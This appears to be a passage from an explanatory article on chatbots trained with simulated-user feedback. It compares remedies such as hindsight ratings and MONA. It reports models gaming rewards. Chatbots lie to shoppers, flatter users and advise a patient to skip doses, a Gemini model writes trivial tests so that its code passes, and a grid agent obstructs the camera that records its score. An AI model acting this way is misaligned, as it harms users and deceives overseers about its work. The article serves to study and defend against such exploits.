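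| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | Usefulness to the shopper |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After the outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After the outcome, weaker outcome simulator | 0.49 | 0.12 |

A developer who looked only at satisfaction would choose the most harmful chatbot. Training on a fixed set of comparisons gave a similar pattern, though immediate feedback did less damage (usefulness was −0.51). The team found the same problem and the same improvement when chatbots recommended restaurants and online courses.

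The simulated consequences may be wrong. The last row of the table shows a run in which the small chatbot's own model simulated them instead of a much larger one. The smaller model made more mistakes, but the chatbot still ended up helping shoppers on average.

Simple arithmetic suggests why. Suppose a pleased buyer gives a rating of 1, a disappointed buyer −1 and someone who buys nothing 0. If the outcome simulator mistakenly reports that a bad purchase was fine with probability e, a lie that causes such a purchase earns on average

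e − (1 − e) = 2e − 1

An honest agent makes no sale and gets a reward of 0, so lying earns a higher expected reward only if the simulator is wrong more than half the time. Occasional random mistakes weaken the training signal against lying but don't reverse it.

Consistent mistakes are much more dangerous. In the risky-advice setting, the transplant patient in effect gave a rating after experiencing the consequence of skipping a dose, but the simulator wrongly made the patient feel wonderful. Liang and colleagues point out that a chatbot has no incentive to distort an outcome simulator that never reads its messages. The chatbot can still learn to steer users towards choices whose simulated outcomes are too good.

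The simulation must also run long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that when the evaluator sees N steps of consequences, the comparison between two ways of behaving is wrong by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

where γ is how much each step counts relative to the one before. With γ = 0.9, the limit is about 3.1 times the range of rewards after 10 steps and 0.05 times after 50. The formula assumes that the outcomes shown are accurate. Whether a television has 8K resolution becomes clear as soon as it is switched on, but the effects of encouraging an addiction may take years to appear.

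Users also learn little in hindsight about opportunities they gave up. In the human test, people who bought nothing received no new information before giving their second rating. A booking agent that talks a customer out of a trip could therefore keep its good rating, unless the simulation also showed what the trip would have been like.

### Limiting how far ahead the agent is rewarded

Some exploits need several turns, such as first persuading the transplant patient to skip a dose and then collecting a better rating from a cheerful patient. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose removing the connection between the two. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action to maximise

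reward now + expected later rewards

while MONA maximises

reward now + approval now

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing what happens. The agent can still learn to ask a question that helps three turns later, but only if the overseer recognises its value at the time.

In one of the three MONA experiments, a Gemini model first wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for writing tests checked whether they were correct but not whether they covered the task well. Ordinary training taught the model to write tests that all had the same answer, so that trivial code would pass. The model trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward but did much better on separate, high-quality tests.

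MONA would not have helped in the therapy or political settings, where one flattering reply earned the whole rating. Farquhar and colleagues state that MONA cannot fix such single-step exploits and give sycophancy as an example. A false booking confirmation also needs only one reply. MONA also would not help if the simulated user supplied the approval, because the agent would still have an incentive to mislead whoever approves its current action.

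No published work appears to test MONA on simulated users. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced one of the original tests, in which an agent moves blocks around a grid and can obstruct the camera that records its score. The paper suggests later work on content recommendation, where a system may slowly shift users' preferences. The closest evidence comes from the recommender simulations described earlier, where planning only one step ahead lowered engagement but led to recommendations that suited users' original tastes much better.

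Liang and colleagues use hindsight ratings, collected after the outcome is known, because the agent can distort evaluators' predictions, whereas Farquhar and colleagues' MONA relies on predictions because the agent may have tampered with the measured outcome. In tests of MONA, multi-step exploits could return when the approval depended on outcomes. The better choice depends on whether the agent can more easily influence predictions or outcomes. A shop chatbot can easily mislead a shopper about a television but cannot change its resolution. But an agent that can alter the user's tastes can also change how the user judges the outcome.

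### Costs and combinations

| Remedy | Main cost | Exploits left open |
|---|---|---|
| Safety data | More training data, and benchmark scores that may mislead | Harm in situations the added data does not cover |
| Veto model | A judge must read each conversation, and much of the training data may be lost | Borderline flattery and subtle steering |
| Database check | Every task needs a definite correct result | Drawing out hints, and lies that leave the database unchanged |
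| Gates for leaked answers | Judges must check the tutor's replies | Leaks that the judge misses |
| Ratings after the outcome | The developer must simulate what happens to the user | Discouragement, late harm and outcomes that look too good |
| MONA | An overseer must predict the value of each step, and the agent may miss good strategies that the overseer does not understand | Flattery and lies in a single reply |

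In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against training the systems of the time with MONA because they considered the risks too limited to justify the lost performance. Agents have become much more capable since then.

Several of the other remedies complement each other because they cover different exploits. A booking service could check the database, compare the agent's claims with it, and train the agent with a simulated customer that does not reveal its goal in response to vague questions. Most of these measures don't depend on the simulated user's opinion. Nobody has yet tested this combination.

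A therapy chatbot is much harder to protect. No database records whether its advice was good, and a simulated recovery from addiction is largely guesswork. The veto model can remove the worst conversations, but the agent can learn from the borderline ones that remain. Developers of such a chatbot may do better to leave the user's approval out of the reward, even though they would lose much of the personalisation that makes user feedback attractive.
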